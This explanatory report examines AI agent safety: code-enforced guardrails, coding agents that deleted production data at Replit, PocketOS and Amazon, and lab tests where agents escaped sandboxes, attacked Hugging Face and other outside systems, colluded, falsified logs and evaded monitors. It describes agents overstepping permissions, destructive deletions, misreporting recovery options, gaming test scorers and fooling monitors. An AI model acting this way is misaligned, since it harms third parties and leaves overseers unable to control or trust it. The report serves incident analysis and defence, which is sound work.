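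The researchers then examined three sets of precise rules and judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 that applied, or 74%. The count was 42 of 51 for an airline's customer service agent, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for an agent that handles medical records. All but five of the 93 needed only simple methods, such as checking a tool's inputs or requiring confirmation. The other five needed more complex techniques for tracking the order of actions or the flow of information.

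Language models generated the medical rules, because the original benchmark had none. Without those rules, the share rises to 59 of 69, or 86%. But all three agents have narrow jobs and a fixed set of tools, which makes precise rules easier to write. The share would probably be lower for a coding agent that can run almost any program, or for a company with vague policies.

Some rules depend on the meaning of a conversation. The airline agent, for example, should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but people who ask for "something to make up for the delay" would get nothing. Code also cannot reliably tell whether an agent has invented a fact or kept a neutral tone. For such rules, companies still need a well-trained model, and perhaps a second model to check its answers.

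Hong and colleagues also ran the agents with and without the guardrails. The agents had the full rules in their system prompts in both cases.

| Test and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
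| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails on, no run broke an enforceable rule, but the design guaranteed this because the same code defined and blocked violations. It is more informative that the guardrails did not reduce task completion. The in-car and medical agents completed more tasks, and their gains were large enough that they were unlikely to be due to chance. The airline test had only 50 tasks, and GPT-4o completed six more and GPT-5 one more. Either gain could easily be due to chance.

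The researchers suggest that blocking an action can help because the model receives the reason for the failure and tries again. A platform that only stops the agent loses this benefit. Copilot Studio, for example, stops the agent when an outside check blocks an action and shows the user a message that their request was blocked.

The models in the study are old, and newer ones may break fewer rules. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut violations on the airline test by more than half. But GPT-5 did much worse when users deliberately tried to make the medical agent break a rule, failing 62% of 50 such tasks. The US National Science Foundation and an unrestricted gift from Google supported the research.

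### When a permitted action hits the wrong record

Even a correct refund rule would not stop the model from refunding the wrong $30 order. The customer owns both orders and the amount is under the limit, so every check passes. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a design that addresses this kind of mistake with typed action contracts. Each contract defines an action the agent may take, the information the action requires, who may use it, how to check the request and which part of the company's software carries it out.

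For example, a user asks the agent to change the address of a client named Smith. The agent sees only the actions that this user is allowed to perform. If three clients match the name, the system returns all three and makes no change until the user picks one. It then checks the new address against the same rules that apply when an employee fills in the form, and the company's existing software makes the change. For more consequential actions, the system can also require the user's confirmation.

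Sohail and Haider ran 25 trials of the design in a business application. The agent completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe actions. It completed only 17 when the added permission filters, input checks and confirmations were turned off. The application's own access controls caught most of the errors in that version, but the agent changed the wrong record twice. The user had permission to make both changes and the data was in the right format, so the application's controls did not block them.

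The trials illustrate the problem well but provide little evidence of how often it occurs. Sohail and Haider tested a system they had designed themselves, and with no unsafe actions in 25 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. The difference in completed tasks could also be due to chance. Some protections don't depend on these statistics, because the code always hides actions the user isn't allowed to perform. The check for ambiguous names is less certain. If the model supplies the wrong client's ID instead of searching for "Smith", the system finds exactly one match, and only a confirmation step would give the user a chance to notice.

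## Deleted production data: who was blamed and what would have stopped it

In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted or reportedly deleted live systems, using access that those systems accepted as valid. Programmers call live systems "production" and usually test changes first on separate copies, called development or staging. The people involved disagreed about who should have kept the agent out of production. Most of the evidence comes from companies and customers with reputations to protect, and some comes from the agents' own explanations, which are unreliable.

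### Replit: a code freeze that nothing enforced

Replit sells a platform where people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app this way. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands anyway, deleting 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

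The agent could reach this data because the app used a single database for both development and live records. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for this, saying it never imagined they shared one.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks, including for database changes.

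It is unclear whether the agent was deceptive. SaaStr writes that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but also that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made an honest mistake about the rollback. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 52 AI incidents, states that the agent created 4,000 fake users to hide the deletion, but neither SaaStr nor Fortune reports this. The agent also said that it had "panicked", but a model can give a plausible reason for an action that isn't the real cause.

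Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame the customer. In a post reproduced by Hackaday (2025), he said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

### PocketOS: a token that could do too much

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page dates the deletion of its production database to Friday, April 24, 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its database was on Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS was therefore the deployer, Cursor the platform provider and Anthropic the model developer. Railway was a fifth kind of party, an infrastructure provider, which ran the systems the agent acted on but supplied no part of the agent.

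In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that credentials did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used a Railway access token from a file unrelated to its task, and nine seconds later the database and its backups were gone. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it also permitted deletions.

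The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars they had booked, but the rental businesses had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By April 27 Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so it makes the final loss look larger than it was.

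The agent had safety instructions. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. A Railway volume is not part of Git, a version control system, so the rule's wording did not cover this deletion, although its purpose clearly did. Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules.

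Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment. The PocketOS token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

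Each is partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but they mainly limited where a token worked, and Crane also wanted limits on what a token could do. A token created to manage a production service's web addresses might still have been able to delete that service's storage.

Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. Either way, PocketOS could not recover its recent data without Railway's help.

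### Kiro: an outage that Amazon attributes to permissions

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. In the Financial Times report *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The report does not mention any lost data.

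The engineers' exact instruction is not public. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Other employees said that Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as their operator, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It stressed that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

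The two accounts are mostly compatible. The role made the deletion possible, and the agent, if the four people are right, chose to carry it out. Amazon does not dispute that choice in its public statement. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but might not have considered that a sensible repair. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions instead of the agent.

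By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, according to Amazon's comments in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). So someone had either relaxed that setting or approved the action, but the public accounts do not establish which.

Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second incident. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first said that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second event affected some other part of Amazon, but Amazon has not explained what happened.

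### Who blamed whom

| Party | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer or deployer | The agent ignored orders; one database held test and live data; SaaStr had not realised this | Cursor's safeguards failed; Railway's tokens, deletion process and backups were unsafe | Amazon: an engineer's permissions were too broad. Some employees: engineers let the agent work unsupervised |
| Platform provider | Replit: this should never have been possible | Cursor: no statement that Tom's Hardware had seen | Amazon: permissions, not the agent |
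| Model developer | No statement in these accounts | Anthropic: no statement that Tom's Hardware had seen | No separate statement in these accounts |
| Infrastructure provider | No separate statement in these accounts | Railway: the agent misjudged its task; the token was too broad; Railway's own system deleted data immediately | Amazon, as above |

Amazon filled several roles at once, so the user it blamed was its own employee. At PocketOS, different companies filled those roles, and each could point to a failure by another. Crane wrote that he would address Anthropic's responsibility separately.

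Railway's share of the blame is the hardest to judge. Abdelwahab argues that its programming interface, or API, carried out any request with a valid token, as it always had for automated scripts. But Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents to its platform, and according to Crane it had promoted this the day before the deletion. It knew that some requests would come from software that could misunderstand its task. Railway also controlled what a token permitted, whether a deletion was reversible and where the backups were, none of which Cursor or Anthropic could change.

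### Why an instruction is not an access control

A prompt instruction such as "Do not touch production" makes a harmful tool call less likely but cannot block one. If the model makes the call anyway, the database or cloud provider receives a command and a credential but not the conversation, so the instruction doesn't affect whether it accepts the command.

At this point, an access control checks which actions the credential permits and rejects any others, whatever the model's reasons for attempting them. Crane makes the same distinction when he calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

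An instruction to leave production alone can fail even if the model tries to follow it, because the model may not know which systems are production. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that explanation is accurate, the agent could have believed it was obeying such an instruction and still deleted the live database. If its token had worked only in staging, Railway would have rejected the deletion request despite the agent's mistake.

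Replit has since restricted the agent's database permissions instead of relying on an instruction. Replit says the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent can still redesign the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

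Permissions have gaps too. Replit's guarantee applies to the production database that Replit manages, but an app can also use an outside database through a connection its owner has added, and the same restriction may not cover that database. Access controls also enforce whatever permissions someone has configured, even if those are too broad, as happened in the Kiro incident, according to Amazon.

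Some instructions are also hard to turn into permissions. Separating the databases protects live records, but it does not stop an agent from changing code during a freeze. SaaStr doubted that even Replit's new planning mode, which lets users talk to the agent without risking changes, would truly enforce a freeze.

### What would have prevented the losses

Better training might have prevented all three incidents by making the agent stop and ask before deleting anything. This is unconfirmed because nobody has published a test of another model in the same situation. Crane stresses that he was already using what he considered the best model available. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only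 part of the data. One case does not show how often this happens, and newer models may well make such mistakes less often, but customers still need protection when a mistake occurs.

Claude Code's auto mode has rules against destructive actions, but PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so Anthropic's reviewer could not block the deletion.

Credentials with narrower permissions are the most convincing remedy. Replit's agent could not have deleted the records without write access to live data. A token limited to staging, or to managing web addresses, would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Amazon's explanation implies that a correctly configured role would have prevented the Kiro outage.

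But the customers did not all have the same chance to apply this remedy. Lemkin could not simply choose a safer credential, because the platform had put test and live data in one database. Crane could have chosen a narrower token, if Railway is right, but he did not know how much access his token had. Amazon had the best chance of the three, because it controlled both the agent and the permissions.

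A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not complete it. Crane suggests making users type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would do little, because an agent can do that itself. A message to someone's phone is stronger if the agent cannot read it and the person understands what they are approving. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most dangerous commands, which is a reason not to rely on approval alone.

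A delay before permanent deletion depends less on someone paying attention at the critical moment. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, but its API did not. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the same delay on the API would have given PocketOS ample time to undo the deletion. Delaying volume deletion would not have helped in a case like Replit's, where the agent deleted records inside a database but not the database itself.

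Separate backups would not have prevented any of the deletions, but they would have reduced the damage at PocketOS. If the company had kept a nightly copy with another provider, it would have lost at most about a day of bookings and could have started restoring the rest on Friday. At Replit, the rollback system limited the damage once Lemkin stopped believing the agent. He told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claims. Backups would probably have made less difference to Kiro's outage, because the reported problem was a missing environment, not missing data.

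### What the companies changed

| Company | Change | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Automatic separation of development and production databases | The harness and every customer's default |
| Replit | Better rollbacks, a planning-only mode and access to documentation for the agent | The harness |
| Railway | A 48-hour delay before API deletions, including deletions of backups, become permanent | The infrastructure and every customer's default |
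| Railway | A promised review of how customers choose token permissions | The infrastructure |
| Amazon | Mandatory peer review for production access, and staff training | Its own procedures as a deployer |

None of these changes involved retraining a model. Tom's Hardware had not seen a response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, so any changes those two companies made would not appear here.

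The most useful changes protect customers by default. Replit users no longer have to know that testing and live data should be separate, and Railway customers get the two-day delay without having to turn it on. Both changes also protect against human error. Amazon's peer review takes more work, because another person must examine each request, but it addresses both the cause Amazon gave and the employees' complaint that nobody had checked the work.

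Railway took longer to address its token problem than its deletion problem. In the support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway confirmed to sungkhum that it now delays volume deletion, but customers there were also asking for tokens with narrower permissions. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (September 2026) describes commands that restore a database to an earlier moment as a separate service, leaving the original intact. This could help after an agent deletes individual records, which the delay on deleting volumes does not cover. The same set of commands also manages backups and their schedules, so an agent with access to it might be able to weaken the customer's protection, and a copy outside the Railway account would still be worth keeping.

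Railway also wants agents to connect through a server designed for them instead of using the API directly. Customers choose which projects the agent can reach, and the server offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so the protection depends on what each tool can do and whether the customer has given the agent access to production. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

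## When the labs' own tests reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or using internally reached other organisations' systems. Each lab had trained the model and was usually also the deployer, so it was mostly responsible for a fault in either the model or the harness. Customers still have reason to care which one failed, because they receive the model with whatever dispositions its training produced, while a badly configured test environment stays at the lab.

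In many of these tests, the lab had turned off safeguards its products ship with to measure what the model alone could do. The results therefore do not measure how often the shipped products would cause the same harm.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, explains why the company paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the problem.

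In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and, after about an hour, got past the sandbox restrictions meant to stop it. Both the sandbox and the model failed. The sandbox had a weakness, but earlier models had given up when the same sandbox blocked them.

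In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and worked around a security check that blocked it. It told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve, much like the forty $38 refunds.

OpenAI changed both the model and the harness before restoring limited access. For the model, it built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, after finding that its models became worse at this as tasks went on. For the harness, it added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it, and it made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

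To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, but OpenAI did not publish how many they caught or missed. It rated all the misses as low severity, though a customer might rate at least two of them differently. In one, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop on that machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. In the other, the model explored its user's computing resources and tried to enter those of other employees, without a good reason.

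### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since it restored access. The next day it disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI uses only internally. The models were running with reduced safeguards. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in.

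The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

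The agents seem to have attacked another company mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon had the answers they needed, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they wanted to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built one.

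METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this kind of cooperation.

The agents also tampered with evidence. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified records, though only on a small scale. A deployer therefore needs to keep its logs where the agent cannot alter them.

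METR's investigation has limits. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it says they are often unreliable. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier warning signs or OpenAI's own response.

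According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27. Neither warning stopped the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs.

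These are failures of containment and of the people monitoring it. But OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and it described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Its explanation therefore includes the model, the harness and the staff. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails in its production systems would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is some comfort to customers, although detection would not necessarily have stopped the attack in time.

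### Anthropic's first explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the access.

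Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

The three models behaved differently:

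- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one it was supposed to attack and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then gained access to a security company's systems. It had considered that the internet might be real, but decided that it was simulated.
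- An internal research model broke into a third company's application, eventually recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, Claude had done what Anthropic asked, but Anthropic had given it a false belief. Anthropic was also cautiously encouraged that the research model, its latest, had stopped without being told to.

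This explanation has considerable merit. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that, according to Anthropic, the models did not escape. The connection was already open. Anthropic also accepted responsibility for the fixes instead of leaving them to Irregular. But an operational explanation is easier for a lab to accept, because the lab can repair a test environment without casting doubt on a model it sells.

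### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) added two faults in the models to the operational one: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. A much longer assessment that Anthropic published in September supported both.

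Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. To check those statements, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs after only 1% of its actions. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but mostly did not while absorbed in the task.

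Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, Anthropic gave it clearer signs that the target was a real system. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, as it had without the new evidence. This suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole cause, because weakening the belief did not change the behaviour. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

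The problem with Opus 4.7 was that it almost never checked whether it was allowed to access the real company's site. In unmodified replays, it interacted with the site about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate, but a notice on the site prohibiting access reduced it to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

The internal research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed. When Anthropic replayed the moment it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. July's hopeful comparison between older and newer models rested partly on one lucky run.

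However, some of the new findings suggest that the harness was partly responsible. The research model's practice target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, leaving it with nothing legitimate to attack. Anthropic replayed that moment with an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up within four turns every time.

A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, shows the same problem more clearly. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into an outside organisation's system. Although the harness fault kept it from stopping, it was still reckless to attack a system without checking who owned it.

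### Rerunning the scenario on newer models

Anthropic next built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor ran it on eight models and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Anthropic reports 150 runs. A second group of tests used ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox.

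| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 caused severe harm more than twice as often as any other model. This supports the revised explanation, because the models should have behaved similarly if the set-up alone explained the harm. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, but in the first test they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Their improvement is clearer in the sandbox tests. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the company's own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

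The percentages do not predict what happens in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real customers create such impossible tasks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. If the simulation was unconvincing, some of those runs are less worrying than they look. But the original incidents happened because models wrongly concluded that their environment was fake, so a model that treats a suspected simulation as permission to do harm is still a risk.

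Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it identified a training decision that probably made the model's behaviour worse. It had trained two versions of the model. One was trained on early forms of a few exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The other was trained without them and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and its somewhat worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. It now considers removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

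Training that rewards cheating can have an even larger effect. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the production models attacked. This result makes OpenAI's finding about its own training more significant, but a simulation designed to make attacks easy cannot establish what caused the real incident.

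### Two causes, each of them necessary

The misconfiguration was a necessary cause of Anthropic's incidents, because Claude could not have reached a real company from a sealed environment. The models' dispositions were also necessary, because a model that stopped to check what it was attacking would have left those companies alone even with an open connection. The replays separated the effect of the models' dispositions from that of the misconfiguration by keeping the situation the same and changing the evidence or the model.

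The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet in its tests, as was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The harness worked as AISI had configured it, so a configuration error cannot explain these actions. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default, which suggests that its earlier policy relied too much on the model. OpenAI's models also reached the public internet in separate tests by outside evaluators, including AISI, again with reduced safeguards.

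### Would the shipped safeguards have helped?

In July Anthropic said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. In September it tested this claim on records of the first three incidents, using Claude Code's auto mode, cyber classifiers that block hacking, and a monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness after the fact.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
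|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged it, relying on the model's own reasoning |

The classifiers did best, partly because the instructions described the task as a hacking exercise. The classifiers would have ended all three sessions early, before any model reached a real company. Based on the actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each incident. They are less relevant to an agent that oversteps during office work, which may not involve hacking.

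Auto mode would probably have stopped two of the three attacks. It mostly failed to stop the research model, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary exercise and Anthropic had told the reviewer not to block such exercises. In limited replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar and being blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone.

The offline monitor treated Mythos 5's statements that everything was simulated as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. This supports the decision to hide Claude's messages from the reviewer in Claude Code. But the research model's case is evidence against hiding such text, because the monitor there detected the harm only when the model itself described it. A deployer that uses such monitors would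 do better to run one with the reasoning and another without it.

These results are good news for most customers, but some organisations use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, which is closer to what was tested. The models in the July incidents had also received their normal safety training, so the findings about the models' dispositions apply to released models even where the rates of harm do not.

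### Live websites in October

In September Anthropic wrote that the worst of this behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reports milder problems outside those exercises. Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites and, in one type of case, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

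Anthropic says these actions had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to protect their systems, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders without depending on Claude's judgement, but customers whose agents need the web can't do the same. It also makes tests less realistic, which could make it harder to learn how Claude behaves on real sites.

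### What each lab changed

Both labs changed the model as well as the harness. The table groups new evaluations with changes to the model because they are meant to show, before release, how the model tends to behave.

| Case | Model training and evaluation | Harness and operations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Tests based on observed failures; training to remember instructions in long tasks | Monitoring of whole sequences of actions; more visibility and control for users |
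| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Changes to training; more alignment tests and audits | Stronger network and access protections; regular security testing; closer monitoring; central incident response |
| Anthropic's incidents | Repair or removal of flawed training tasks; more training in when to stop; tests that recreate the incidents | Real-time blocking of attempts to leave a test environment; stronger isolation; rules for outside evaluators; no live web access in internal evaluations |

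OpenAI's closer monitoring includes much more scrutiny of agents' written reasoning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also added scrutiny of tool use at the same time, which is an important second check because monitoring written reasoning can fail, as Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows.

Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators cover much of the test harness that it had previously assumed was sound. Before a test, evaluators should verify that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes outside that scope. The prompt must also state the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no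 access. An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, while a false claim gives the model a reason to dismiss evidence that it is online.

A correct instruction can become less effective as the model takes more turns after receiving it. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action. OpenAI's training for long tasks addresses the same weakness, though neither lab has published evidence that training removes it.

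## The argument that safe action cannot be trained into a model

Some researchers argue that more training cannot fix weaknesses like these, because a model lacks the information it would need to act safely. They would enforce safety in the harness instead. They make a good case that actions are harder to judge than text, but their conclusions go further than their evidence supports.

### Why an action is harder to judge than a text

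*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) starts from how developers made chatbots safe. A chatbot does harm through what it writes, such as instructions for a crime, and a reader can recognise that harm from the text without knowing who asked for it. Developers can therefore label examples of harmful text and train a model to refuse to produce similar text.

The text of an action does not reveal as much. The command "delete_user(7731)" is harmless if the customer asked to close the account and disastrous if nobody did. Li and Zhao argue that developers made a category error when they applied refusal training to agents. They propose that an action is safe only if it meets three conditions:

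- **Competence:** the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- **Restraint:** auth(a) ⊆ A. Here *a* is the action, auth(*a*) is the authority it uses, *A* is the authority the user granted, and ⊆ means "is contained in".
- **Resistance:** the action does not carry out a malicious request or an instruction from an untrusted source.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to demonstrate a company's account deletion feature. The agent is allowed to read any account but delete only test accounts. It calls "delete_user(7731)", which deletes a real customer's account. The call demonstrates the feature, so it arguably meets the competence condition, but it fails the restraint condition because *A* does not include deleting a real customer's account. If the manager had asked the agent to delete that customer's account, the same call would meet all three conditions. If the manager had allowed the agent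 to delete customer accounts but the order came from a line hidden in an email, the call would meet the restraint condition and fail the resistance condition.

Many safety tests record only whether a model refused malicious requests and complied with harmless ones. Such a test gives the same score to two agents that tidy a folder, even if one uses a tool limited to that folder and the other uses a tool with access to the whole account. The safe choice is usually to do the task with less access rather than refuse it.

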